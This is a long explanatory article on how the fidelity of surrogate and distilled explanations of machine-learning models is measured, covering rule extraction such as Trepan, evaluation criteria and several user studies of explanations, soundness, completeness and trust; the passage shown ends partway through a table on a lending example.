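# Fidelity of surrogate and distilled explanations: how agreement with a model is measured, and whether it is the right test

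## What is a surrogate explanation, and what is its fidelity?

A surrogate explanation is a simple model, such as a short decision tree or a few if-then rules, that imitates a complicated predictive model so that people can learn how the complicated one behaves. Fidelity is the degree to which the two models give the same outputs. Both ideas grew out of research on neural networks, models made of many small connected units. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces that research to the end of the 1980s, when S. I. Gallant wrote a routine that turned a simple network into logical rules so that an expert system built on the network could explain its inferences. Surrogates are now a standard tool of explainable AI (XAI), the field that builds and evaluates explanations of machine-learning systems.

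A predictive model is a function that takes a description of a case and returns a prediction. In one problem from Craven's *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), the input is thirteen facts about a patient and the output is a yes-or-no prediction of heart disease. A learning algorithm adjusts the function until its outputs fit a set of examples with known answers, here drawn from the records of 303 patients.

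Craven's heart-disease networks had about 267 adjustable numbers on average, which is tiny by present standards, but reading through them would not have helped much in understanding the predictions. There are many numbers to take in, and the effect of one feature on the prediction usually depends on the values of the others, so nobody can interpret the features one at a time. A property that means something to a doctor may also be spread over many of the units between input and output, and a single unit may play a part in many properties.

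### Making a surrogate

Researchers usually build a surrogate by running the original model on many inputs, recording its outputs, and fitting a simple model to the input-output pairs. Training one model on the outputs of another, instead of on the correct answers, is called distillation. Engineers also distil models just to get one that is smaller or cheaper to run. A distilled model becomes a surrogate when someone offers it as an explanation of the original.

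Distillation differs from ordinary training wherever the original model is wrong. Suppose the network classifies a healthy patient as ill. Ordinary training would give a tree the correct label, "healthy", but distillation gives it the network's label, "ill", so the distilled tree should reproduce the mistake. A tree trained on the correct labels may predict heart disease well, but it doesn't explain the network.

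Distillation also removes the shortage of labelled examples, because the network being explained can label any number of artificial ones. Craven's algorithm, Trepan, grows a decision tree by querying a network, and in his experiments it required 10,000 cases before it chose a test for any branching point. There were only 303 real patients, so Trepan generated nearly all of those cases from the statistics of the real data and used the network's outputs as labels. No doctor could have supplied correct labels for these invented patients.

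### Counting agreement

For a model that sorts cases into classes, fidelity and accuracy are both simple proportions over a set of test inputs:

- Fidelity = inputs on which the surrogate gives the same output as the original model ÷ all test inputs.
- Accuracy = inputs on which a model gives the correct answer ÷ all test inputs.

Zhou writes the same definitions in terms of disagreement. If f_N is the function that the network computes, f_R the function that the extracted rules compute, and h the function that gives the correct answers, then for inputs x from the test set

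fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]

accuracy of the rules = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)]

Suppose an original model and its surrogate each make yes-or-no predictions for the same ten patients. The original is right on eight, the surrogate is right on seven, and the two agree on nine.

| Patients | Original model | Surrogate | Same output? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 7 | right | right | yes |
| 8 | right | wrong | no |
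| 9 and 10 | wrong | wrong | yes |

The surrogate has a fidelity of 90% and an accuracy of 70%, and the original model has an accuracy of 80%. Fidelity does not depend on whether the models are correct, so patients 9 and 10 raise it even though both models get them wrong. Fidelity also does not determine the surrogate's accuracy. If the models had disagreed only on patient 9 instead of patient 8, fidelity would still be 90%, but the surrogate would be right on nine patients. Fidelity does limit the gap between the two models' accuracies, which can be no larger than the share of cases on which their outputs differ, here one in ten.

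*Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) gives the usual reason for wanting high fidelity, which is that people can draw more reliable conclusions from a tree that reflects the network more closely.

Any such figure depends on the input distribution, the population of inputs over which agreement is counted, so the same surrogate can score differently on a different distribution. Craven used test cases that he had withheld from Trepan, because agreement on the cases used to build a surrogate would overstate its fidelity. He also wanted cases from the real distribution of the data, so that common kinds of patient would count for more than rare ones. When the outputs are numbers, such as prices or probabilities, an average distance between the two models' outputs can replace the count of agreements.

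### Whole models and single predictions

A global surrogate imitates the original model on all inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only near one input, such as one patient's data. LIME, a widely used local method from 2016, makes altered copies of a single input, queries the original model on each copy, and fits a small model to the results, with more weight on the copies closest to the input. If the small model is a linear formula, its coefficients serve as attributions, or scores for how much each part of the input affected the output.

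A local surrogate has to imitate less of the model's behaviour, so *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018) ranks rules for one input or its neighbourhood as more faithful than rules for every possible input. However, local rules have lower coverage, which is the share of inputs to which an explanation applies. A decision tree returns a class for every possible input, while a set of rules may leave some inputs uncovered. An explanation of one patient's diagnosis may not apply to the next patient's.

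Older texts use "global" and "local" differently. Craven calls a method "global" if it describes a network's outputs directly in terms of its inputs, and "local" if it describes the network unit by unit.

### Two routes into a network

Craven's distinction corresponds roughly to the two main approaches to rule extraction, which turns networks into if-then rules. Decompositional methods use the network's units and weights, while pedagogical methods, such as Trepan, learn only from its inputs and outputs.

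Craven illustrates what a rule extractor is after with a network small enough to check by hand. It has five yes-or-no inputs, x1 to x5, each of which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The network answers yes when

6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 − 4·x5 > 9

and no otherwise (x4 has a weight of zero). Three rules follow from the weights. The network answers yes if

- x1, x2 and x3 are all present;
- x1 and x2 are present and x5 is absent;
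- x1 and x3 are present and x5 is absent.

The middle rule holds because x1 and x2 together contribute 10, and only x5 could pull the total below that. The rule applies only when x5 is absent, so x3 and x4 make no difference. Someone without access to the weights could find the same rules by querying the network on all 32 combinations of inputs.

Both approaches get harder as networks grow. With hidden units between input and output, a decompositional method writes rules for each unit in terms of the units that feed it, then combines them. This usually takes less computing time than a closed-box method, according to Craven, but tends to apply to fewer kinds of network. A closed-box method that searches for rules has rapidly more to search as inputs are added. A rule may require each input, forbid it or leave it out, so n yes-or-no inputs allow 3ⁿ possible rules, which is 243 for five inputs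 and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Early methods limited the number of conditions in a rule to keep the search manageable. Trepan avoids the search by sampling inputs and fitting a tree. It needs only a model's outputs, so Craven could apply it to groups of twenty networks voting together as readily as to one. Hybrid methods, known as eclectic, use knowledge of the network's insides to assist an algorithm that learns symbolic rules.

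### The four criteria of 1995

The names of these routes come from Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), who argued in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* that neural networks might never reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation. They also proposed four criteria for judging extracted rules: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. In practice, researchers compute fidelity and accuracy as the proportions above. Consistency requires that rules extracted under different training sessions classify the test examples the same way. Comprehensibility is how easily people can understand the rules, and Zhou reports that researchers measure it by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

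No single criterion is enough to judge a surrogate. If a surrogate for the five-input network always output "no", it would be perfectly consistent and as short as a model can be. It would even have 75% fidelity over the 32 input combinations, because the network outputs "no" on 24 of them.

Comprehensibility is the loosest of the four criteria in practice. Craven measured it by counting a tree's branching points and the features named in its tests. He reasoned that simpler descriptions are easier to understand, other things being equal, and cited psychological work in support, but the count itself involves no readers. Zhou found the four criteria still dominant in 2004, but objected that fidelity and accuracy serve different goals and should not both apply to the same set of rules.

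### Fidelity, faithfulness, soundness and completeness

The rule-extraction researchers measured fidelity by comparing outputs alone. Faithfulness is stricter, because it requires an explanation to reflect how the model reaches its outputs. Craven's three rules agree with the five-input network on all 32 input combinations, so their fidelity is 100%. But the network adds up weighted numbers and compares the total with a threshold, rather than checking rules. Whether the rules are faithful depends on how much of that procedure an explanation should preserve, and counting matching outputs can't determine that.

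In a 2013 experiment with human readers, Todd Kulesza and colleagues defined the soundness of an explanation as how truthful each part of it is about the system, and its completeness as how much of the system it describes.

The five-input network can illustrate both soundness and completeness. Suppose an explanation contains only the rule that the network outputs yes when x1, x2 and x3 are present. This rule is sound but incomplete, since it is true wherever it applies but covers only 4 of the 32 combinations, half of those for which the network outputs yes. Now suppose a second explanation contains all three rules but drops the condition on x5 from the middle one, leaving "yes if x1 and x2 are present". It accounts for every yes, but it is partly unsound because it is wrong for the two combinations in which x1, x2 and x5 are present and x3 is absent. If both explanations default to "no"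 where no rule applies, the first agrees with the network on 28 of the 32 combinations and the second on 30, so the partly unsound explanation has the higher fidelity score.

Papers use these terms inconsistently, so the formula behind a reported score is a safer guide to what it measures than its name. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of automatic measures for explanations, notes that the literature often uses faithfulness, truthfulness and fidelity interchangeably. It defines fidelity as the requirement that an explanation reflect the model's true reasoning, which is faithfulness in the sense above. It then divides fidelity into correctness, which is close to soundness, and completeness. In *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), by contrast, "correctness" is another name for accuracy, which is measured against the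 true answers.

Dembinsky and colleagues nevertheless score correctness and completeness as one criterion. They argue that a heatmap misrepresents the model if it marks only one of several relevant regions of an image or if it adds irrelevant ones, while in practice the two faults are hard to measure separately. Correctness and completeness can be cleanly separated for the five-input network only because its whole behaviour can be written out on a page, which is true of few models that need a surrogate.

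### How reviewers group the criteria now

The 2025 review gives a sense of how far the list has grown since 1995. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that proposed a measure of explanation quality or a variant of one, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and assigned the groups to seven criteria:

- parsimony: the explanation is concise;
- plausibility: it fits human expectations;
- coverage: every case has an explanation;
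- fidelity: it reflects the model's true reasoning;
- continuity: similar cases receive similar explanations;
- consistency: repeated runs on the same case give the same explanation;
- efficiency: the method is quick to compute and works for many kinds of model.

The reviewers deliberately left accuracy off the list. They consider it meaningful only for some types of explanation, including surrogates, and they limit their criteria to how an explanation relates to the model it explains. They treat fidelity as the foundation for the other criteria because, they argue, an explanation that is allowed to be incorrect or incomplete could be arbitrary. Of the 41 groups of measures, 18 address fidelity directly and 3 more do so in part.

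For surrogates, thirty-four publications proposed a version of what the reviewers call output faithfulness, or agreement in outputs, while three proposed a measure of internal faithfulness. These figures count proposals, not how often people use each measure, but they show where researchers have put their effort. The reviewers also worry about circularity, because people who build surrogates commonly optimise the same quantity that they later report as evidence of quality. A test case with a known correct explanation would provide an independent check, but the review lists no such measure for surrogates. The reviewers suggest this is probably because a single correct surrogate is difficult to define when several equivalent ones may exist.

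## What did Kulesza and colleagues find about fidelity and people's understanding?

Measuring how often a surrogate agrees with its original model doesn't show whether people learn anything from the surrogate. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) gave people explanations of a music recommender at several levels of fidelity and assessed how well each person came to understand the recommender.

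Kulesza and colleagues studied explanations for a practical reason. People who want to correct a recommender's mistakes need some idea of how it works, but commercial systems tended to keep explanations very short. Pandora, a music service, described each recommendation in a single sentence. However, readers have limited time and may ignore a longer explanation if it looks like too much work.

Kulesza and colleagues split fidelity into soundness ("nothing but the truth") and completeness ("the whole truth"). They took the names from formal logic, where a deductive system is sound if everything it proves is true and complete if it can prove every truth.

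A designer can lower an explanation's soundness or completeness separately. For example, describing a set of rules when the system actually adds up weighted features makes the explanation less sound, while listing only some of the similar users whose tastes the system used makes it less complete.

### How the recommender worked

The recommender chose artists first and songs second. Each participant named five artists for an imagined playlist. The system then searched a year of listening records from about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 listeners whose favourite artists overlapped most with the participant's (the k-nearest-neighbours method, with k = 15). It recommended 20 artists based on what those listeners played.

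The 25 most popular songs by each artist gave 500 candidates. For each participant, the researchers trained a separate classifier on 3,000 songs to predict which candidates that person would like. Half of the training songs were those the neighbours had played most, used as examples of songs the participant would like. The other half, used as examples of dislikes, came from listeners who shared no artists with the neighbours. The data described each song by features such as tempo, energy, loudness and key.

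The classifier was a bagged ensemble of 100 decision trees. In bagging, each tree is trained on a different random sample of the training examples, and the trees then vote on new cases. If 93 of the 100 trees predicted that someone would like a song, the system gave that prediction a certainty of 93%. It put the eight songs with the highest certainty on the playlist.

### Four versions of the explanation

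Participants received their explanations on paper, and soundness varied only on the sheet headed "Why this Song". At high soundness, the sheet showed trees from the actual ensemble, each as a list of features and the range that a song had to fall within. At medium soundness, it showed one decision tree that the researchers had trained on the ensemble's outputs, using a variation on the technique behind Craven's Trepan. At low soundness, it showed a decision stump, a tree with a single test, trained the same way, so the sheet might explain a song by its danceability alone. The researchers thought the stump was comparable to explanations in commercial products, such as a film recommendation that mentions only the genre.

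Everyone received a full list of the features that the recommender could use. The other sheets differed between the groups, and completeness depended on how much people received beyond this list.

| Version | People | Basis of the song explanation | Neighbours shown | Certainty shown | Overview of the whole process |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High soundness, high completeness | 4 | trees from the ensemble | 15 | yes | yes |
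| Medium soundness, medium completeness | 5 | one derived tree | 10 | yes | no |
| High soundness, low completeness | 4 | trees from the ensemble | 5 | no | no |
| Low soundness, high completeness | 4 | one derived stump | 15 | yes | yes |

The 17 participants were aged 19 to 34, and none had a background in computer science. The researchers randomly assigned them to the four versions. After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had recommended it. Participants completed a questionnaire at the end.

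The researchers used the answers to score each participant's mental model, meaning their picture of how the recommender worked. They subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Participants gained credit for naming a feature the system used, saying that a recommendation depended on a combination of features, or explaining that the artists came from similar listeners. They lost credit for naming a feature the system didn't use or describing its reasoning as a single path through a decision tree.

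### What people understood

Kulesza and colleagues found that people given the fullest version, which was high in both soundness and completeness, had three of the four best scores, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest version to overload people and the medium version to strike the best balance. Only people in the fullest group correctly described how the system selected songs, and only one of them made an incorrect statement in the final questionnaire. Nobody understood everything, and the best score was 8.4.

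People who received more complete explanations knew the features better. The two high-completeness groups named an average of 5.5 valid features and 4.6 invalid ones, compared with 4.3 valid and 6.3 invalid for everyone else. They were also more likely to understand how the system chose artists. The overview of the whole process seems to have helped with this. People rarely consulted it, but half of those who did described the process correctly, a higher share than for any other sheet. Showing the system's certainty seems to have had very little effect, since only two participants mentioned it.

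Soundness had no such clear benefit. The two high-soundness groups named about as many valid and invalid features as the other participants, but they understood less well how the system chose artists. They also made more remarks expressing uncertainty or a need for further detail, an average of 7.0 per person compared with 3.3 for the other participants.

The researchers' explanation is that the sheet of ensemble trees took up people's attention. High-soundness participants looked at "Why this Song" during 7.6 songs on average, compared with 6.3 in the low-soundness group, and went back to sheets for earlier songs more often. One said the sheet was hard to look at and that she was searching for similarities from song to song. Participants with high soundness and low completeness had the most difficult sheet and no overview to fit it into, and their scores were among the worst in the study.

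One piece of evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. High-soundness participants viewed the overview 0.8 times on average, against 1.4 for the low-soundness group, which suggests that the tree sheets distracted the high-soundness participants. But only one of the two high-soundness groups had the overview, and Kulesza and colleagues don't specify whether the average covers both. If it does, the four people who had the overview viewed it about 1.6 times each, slightly more than the low-soundness group.

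### Effort and trust

Participants also rated whether learning about the recommender was worth their time, and how much mental demand, effort and frustration it involved. The researchers subtracted the costs from the benefits. The low-soundness, high-completeness group had the most favourable balance, more than three times as positive as that of either group with less completeness. (The paper's abstract nevertheless associates very low soundness with more mental demand, which was one of the costs.)

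The same group trusted its explanations least. The trust score was the sum of participants' ratings of whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important. The three lowest scores all came from people who had read about the stump. One of them couldn't understand why the explanation kept using loudness instead of energy or anything else. Most people with the fullest explanations correctly judged them both sound and complete.

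However, people could not tell soundness and completeness apart. Their ratings of the two differed by only 1.5 points on average on a 21-point scale. Even the stump group rated its explanations as slightly more sound than complete, although they were designed to be more complete than sound. A reader who notices one defect may rate the whole explanation lower.

Based on these results, Kulesza and colleagues recommend giving people explanations that are both sound and complete. They suggest reducing soundness but keeping completeness if the intended users don't think such explanations are worth reading.

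### How well does the study support that ranking?

The ranking is based partly on a comparison of the two versions that were high in only one quality. People whose explanations were high only in completeness had the second-best average score and the best understanding of how the system chose artists. Those whose explanations were high only in soundness did poorly on both. The medium group, whose explanations were also not fully complete, also performed poorly.

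Each version had four or five participants, so one attentive or confused person could change its average a lot. Kulesza and colleagues describe the work as qualitative and report no significance tests for these differences. The results are better evidence about the kinds of mistakes people make than about the size of any effect.

The pooled averages also mix soundness with completeness. One high-soundness group saw a complete explanation and the other a very incomplete one, while one of the other two groups saw a complete explanation and the other a moderately complete one. Any harm from missing information therefore looks like an effect of high soundness. The clearest case is the apparent decline in understanding of artist selection as soundness rose. The trees and the stump were about songs, so lowering soundness didn't change what people read about artists. But everyone in the low-soundness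 group had the overview and all 15 neighbours, while half of the high-soundness participants had no overview and saw five neighbours, so the difference in completeness alone could produce the trend.

Two comparisons in the design each change only one dimension. Between the two groups with high completeness, the group with high soundness did better and was the only one to describe song selection correctly. Between the two groups with high soundness, the group with high completeness did much better. Taken at face value, the first comparison shows that soundness helped people who already had a complete explanation, which is not visible in the pooled averages.

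The two reductions also have no common unit. One replaced 100 trees with a single test, and the other removed the overview, the certainty score and ten neighbours. The study can suggest that the second reduction lowered these participants' scores more, but it can't establish that completeness matters more than soundness in general, particularly since the overview described part of the process that participants earned points for knowing.

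### Why a matching tree still counts as unsound

Kulesza and colleagues trained their derived tree and stump by distillation, so they could have counted how often each gave the same output as the ensemble, but they report no such percentage. Their "high", "medium" and "low" soundness levels are relative and follow from the form of the explanation, and they cannot be converted into fidelity scores like those Craven or Zhou computed.

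Ranking the explanations by fidelity might not give the same order as ranking them by soundness. If the derived tree gave the same answer as the ensemble on all 500 candidate songs, its fidelity would be 100%, but its soundness would still be medium, because the recommender used a vote of 100 trees. A reader who mastered the derived tree could predict every recommendation and would still lose credit for saying that the recommender followed a single path through a tree. A surviving example of the high-soundness sheet shows four of the 100 actual trees, but a vote among those four could easily disagree with the full ensemble more often than a tree trained to imitate it.

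Soundness in this sense is therefore closer to faithfulness than to fidelity. Even Craven's three rules for the five-input network would lose soundness, because Kulesza and colleagues use replacing weighted features with rules as their example of such a loss.

In a later paper, *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues explicitly advise designers not to explain a model as if it were less complex than it is. Explaining a neural network as a decision tree reduces soundness, they write, because it explains a different model. One alternative they suggest is choosing a model that needs little simplification. They followed this advice in EluciDebug, a prototype that sorts messages into folders by adding up the evidence from individual words and shows users those words and their weights. Participants who used it understood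 the system 52% better than those who used a conventional version, and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of soundness, however, because EluciDebug users also had new tools for making corrections.

### Deeper surrogate trees

Zhang, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Integrated Evaluation Framework for XAI*, ran a larger experiment with surrogate trees. They told 57 psychology undergraduates that a nearly perfect AI could identify which of two regions a wine came from, using seven measurements such as alcohol and colour intensity. Some students received a decision tree one, two or three levels deep as an explanation of the AI, while a control group received no tree. All the students then practised classifying wines with feedback and took a test without feedback.

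Students with any of the trees classified wines more accurately than the control group, but the depth of the tree made little difference to their accuracy. Students with the deepest tree took roughly three times as long per decision as those with the shallowest. They also rated their understanding of the AI and their trust in it more highly.

The shallow trees seem to have done some harm, since students with trees of one or two levels generally trusted the AI less than students with no explanation. This fits the 2013 result for the stump, also a one-level tree, although people in that study were rating the explanation and not the recommender.

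Zhang and colleagues treat depth as a measure of fidelity, but they don't report how often each tree agreed with the AI. A deeper tree also contains more detail and takes longer to use, so any of these differences could have raised the ratings. The researchers suggest that students may have justified the time they spent on a deep tree by deciding the system deserved trust. They expect added depth to stop helping at some point, but the three levels they tested were too few to show where.

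### Fidelity and trust

In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) separated explanation quality from model quality. Participants decided whether each of 15 tweets was offensive, then classified the same tweets again with help from an automatic classifier. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave usable responses.

The researchers used three classifiers. A neural network was right on 97% of the test tweets, and a deliberately weakened linear model was right on 76%. The third was the same kind of neural network trained on reversed labels, so it was right on only 3%. Each participant saw one classifier, either with no explanation or with four highlighted words per tweet. The highlighted words were either those that most influenced the classifier (high fidelity) or random ones (low fidelity).

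To check the difference, the researchers ran the same classifier on the highlighted words alone and counted how often it gave the same label as it had for the full tweet. This tests an attribution rather than a surrogate, but it does measure the fidelity of the explanations participants saw.

| Classifier accuracy | Agreement, chosen words | Agreement, random words | Trust, chosen words | Trust, random words | Trust, no explanation |
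| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 98% | 74% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 100% | 77% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 97% | 72% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Trust here is the average score on a questionnaire about the system. The accuracy of the classifier mattered most, and no explanation raised trust above the level without one. Fidelity made a difference only for the middling classifier, where random highlights lowered trust and well-chosen ones did not. (Four random words were enough to reproduce the label about three times in four, so a fidelity score in the seventies can belong to an explanation with no real content.)

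Papenmeier and colleagues also recorded how often participants abandoned a correct answer because the classifier disagreed. With the 97% classifier, this happened in 36% of the possible cases when the highlights were faithful, 17% when they were random and 6% when there were none. Faithful explanations apparently made people more willing to accept a good classifier's rare mistakes, even though they didn't report trusting it more. However, each participant had only one chance to make this error, and the researchers call the behavioural results ambiguous and highly variable.

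People's ratings of their own understanding, which Zhang and colleagues relied on, may partly reflect whether they agree with the model. The 97% and 3% classifiers are equally predictable, since one gives the opposite answer to the other, but participants rated the 3% classifier as much less predictable and said they understood it less.

Low fidelity doesn't always reduce trust. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people made numerical guesses while seeing a model's prediction, and the researchers measured trust by how close each guess was to the prediction. Faulty explanations did not significantly reduce trust by this measure. People did rate random explanations lower than good ones, at 4.71 against 5.37 out of 7, so they may have noticed the difference without acting on it.

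Explanations in fluent prose may make the problem harder. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite earlier work in which people who saw one explanation at a time found a language model's answers as trustworthy with unfaithful explanations as with genuine ones. Their own experiment didn't vary fidelity. They gave 25 people in each condition difficult science and mathematics problems with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong, and asked whether each answer was correct.

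People accepted 75% of the model's correct answers when they saw an argument in favour of the answer, compared with 61% when they saw the answer alone. Their acceptance of wrong answers, calculated from the reported accuracy figures, also rose, from about 53% to 58%. Palod and colleagues call such explanations "persuasive but not informative", which is a little strong because accuracy rose from 54% to 58%. But the explanations clearly persuaded people more than they helped them find errors. Showing arguments both for and against the answer worked better, raising accuracy to 60% and lowering acceptance of wrong answers to about 47%. A rise in trust is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful or that its readers have understood anything.

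### Fidelity and understanding at measured levels

None of these experiments shows how much fidelity people need to understand a model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, addressed this by setting the quality of an explanation at exact levels. They note that earlier experiments had mostly compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, often on tasks such as identifying birds, where people can make up for a bad explanation by looking for themselves.

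Baer and colleagues removed that help by inventing the data. They showed 200 participants wavy curves, each made of 200 points. A 30-point stretch of each curve contained either a peak, which made the curve class A, or a valley, which made it class B. The rest of the curve had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so people couldn't easily find the important one unaided. A coloured heatmap marked the stretch that the supposed AI had used. There was no trained model, so the researchers knew the correct explanation in every case.

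They lowered correctness by sliding the heatmap sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the true stretch. Each person worked at one level of correctness, with 20 practice curves followed by 20 test curves, and had to predict which class the AI would choose. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average share of AI decisions predicted |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% |
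| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Performance fell clearly between 100% and 70%, and the further fall to 55% was negligible. The drop of 6.6 percentage points between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues interpret the results as a threshold below which a worse explanation does no further damage, because people have already learned almost nothing. They can't say exactly where the threshold is.

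The averages hide a split among the participants. With fully correct heatmaps, some people predicted the AI very well while others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than three-quarters right. Lower correctness reduced the number of people who worked out the rule, rather than simply making everyone slightly worse. Many people did not understand the AI even with fully correct heatmaps, much as the best participants in 2013 still had gaps in their mental models.

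Some people who predicted the AI accurately described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what it was using. Kulesza and colleagues had scored people on their descriptions, so the two studies measured different abilities and might have ranked the same people differently. Participants' own ratings correlated with their performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so someone with a faulty explanation had little way of telling that it had failed.

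The percentages shouldn't be applied to surrogates. A heatmap with 70% correctness points partly at the wrong place in every case, while a surrogate with 70% fidelity matches the model's output in seven cases out of ten, so a reader might learn quite different things from the two. The task also had only one feature to find. In a model with many features, people might learn something useful from an explanation that gets most of them right.

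### What readers add for themselves

Baer and colleagues varied how truthful an explanation was. Completeness has had less direct testing, but *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) bears on it. The paper tested two forms of counterfactual explanation, which describes how an input would have to change for the prediction to be different. A point counterfactual gives a single set of values, whereas an interval counterfactual gives ranges. Only people who received intervals understood the model significantly better than people who received no explanation, and only they showed significantly more trust. An interval describes more of the model's behaviour than a point does, so the result is consistent with a benefit from completeness. It doesn't show that intervals are significantly better than points, which would need a direct comparison.

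An incomplete explanation can also mislead people who fill in what is missing. Every participant in the 2013 study assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, even though they all had a complete list of its inputs. One woman read the list several times and still asked whether the computer used the lyrics.

Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this tendency with 200 people in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They kept fidelity perfect by explaining models simple enough to read directly, a decision tree and a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features to estimate a probability. Lakkaraju and Bastani studied surrogates designed to misrepresent a model, but here every explanation was true, so the only danger was that people would draw the wrong conclusions from it.

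The models predicted whether someone was at high or low risk of a chronic disease from seven measurements, including glucose and body mass index (BMI). Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall;
- a map of how one person's prediction would change if two of the measurements varied;
- a counterfactual for one person;
- the model itself, as a tree diagram or an equation with its weights.

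For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One statement was about something the explanation showed. The other was relevant but went beyond the explanation, so the correct answer was always "impossible to infer". For example, after seeing the bar chart, a participant might have to judge whether raising someone's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The chart shows how much each measurement matters, but not whether it raises or lowers the predicted risk.

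People were better at recognising what an explanation showed than what it left out. The two formats they understood best, the bar chart and the map, were also the ones they most often read too much into. People who drew unsupported conclusions were more confident than those who realised they couldn't tell.

These results partly support the concern about completeness, because true but partial explanations produced false beliefs. But they don't show that adding information would solve the problem. The full model was less misleading than the bar chart but harder to understand, and the counterfactual was also less misleading, even though it described only one change for one person. Xuan and colleagues suggest that explanations should state their limits. The 2013 participants had a full list of the recommender's inputs and still wondered about the lyrics, so a statement of limits may need to name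 the specific things people are likely to assume.

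## How is fidelity measured for a surrogate of a whole model?

Since 1995, the usual test of a global surrogate has been to compare its outputs with the original model's. Dembinsky and colleagues list many versions of this test, which differ in how they compare the outputs and which inputs they use. Craven's Trepan uses fidelity both to decide where to grow its decision tree and to score the finished tree.

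### How Trepan grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, call the network an oracle, a source that can answer any query from the tree learner. Trepan starts by having the network label all the training examples, and puts them in a single leaf. It then repeats four steps:

1. Choose the leaf where a split could raise fidelity the most. Trepan scores each leaf n as reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)). Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all cases that end up in the leaf, and fidelity(n) is the estimated share of those cases on which the tree agrees with the network.
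2. Collect at least 1,000 cases that belong in that leaf, generating new ones if there are too few training examples. The tests on the path to the leaf restrict some of the values. Trepan draws the others at random, one feature at a time, according to how common each value is in the training data. The network labels the new cases.
3. Find a test that separates the network's classes well. Trepan takes the best test on a single feature and tries adding conditions to it. The result may be an "m-of-n" test, which a case passes by meeting at least m of the n conditions listed.
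4. Create a leaf for each outcome of the test and check whether it needs further splitting. Trepan leaves it alone if it can be 95% confident that the network gives the same class to at least 95% of the cases there.

The tree stops growing when no leaf needs splitting or when it has 15 internal nodes (branching points), the number in a full tree with four levels of tests.

The score in step 1 is the share of all cases that fall in the leaf and on which the tree and the network disagree. The scores of all the leaves add up to the tree's total disagreement with the network. For example, a leaf that receives 40% of cases with 90% fidelity contributes 4 percentage points of disagreement. A leaf that receives 10% of cases with 50% fidelity contributes 5, so Trepan would split it first.

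Step 2 matters most deep in the tree. Four levels of even splits leave only about 17 of roughly 270 patients in each leaf, too few to choose the next test well. Trepan always has at least 1,000 cases for that choice.

### Trepan's scores

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four problems: diagnosing heart disease, classifying members of the US Congress by their votes, and recognising functional stretches of DNA (promoters in one task, protein-coding regions in the other). They compared it with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree from the correct labels. They measured accuracy and fidelity on examples withheld from training.

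| Dataset | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | C4.5 internal nodes | Trepan internal nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
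| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four problems, although the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer internal nodes, but node counts slightly understate the size of Trepan's trees because an m-of-n test combines several conditions in one node. When each condition is counted separately, Trepan's trees had 23.8 symbols against C4.5's 11.2 on promoters, and 20.8 against 17.5 on heart disease. Trepan's trees were much smaller only on protein coding, with 36 symbols against 155.

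Craven and Shavlik conclude that the trees closely approximate their networks. That is fair for voting and heart disease, where agreement was high enough that the trees must have copied many of the networks' mistakes. It is more generous for promoters, where the tree disagreed with the network on one case in seven and matched the correct labels slightly more often than it matched the network.

The table gives no baseline for fidelity, so a reader can't tell how far the tree's 92.4% is above the score of a surrogate that always gives the network's most common answer.

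### When one output is rare

Suppose a lender's model rejects 50 of 1,000 applicants. Surrogate A approves everyone. Surrogate B rejects 40 of those 50, but also 40 applicants that the model approves. Each surrogate disagrees with the model on 50 applicants, so both have 95% fidelity. Yet surrogate A contains no information about why the model rejects people, which is probably what an applicant would want to know.

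| Measure | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of matching decisions | 95% | 95% |
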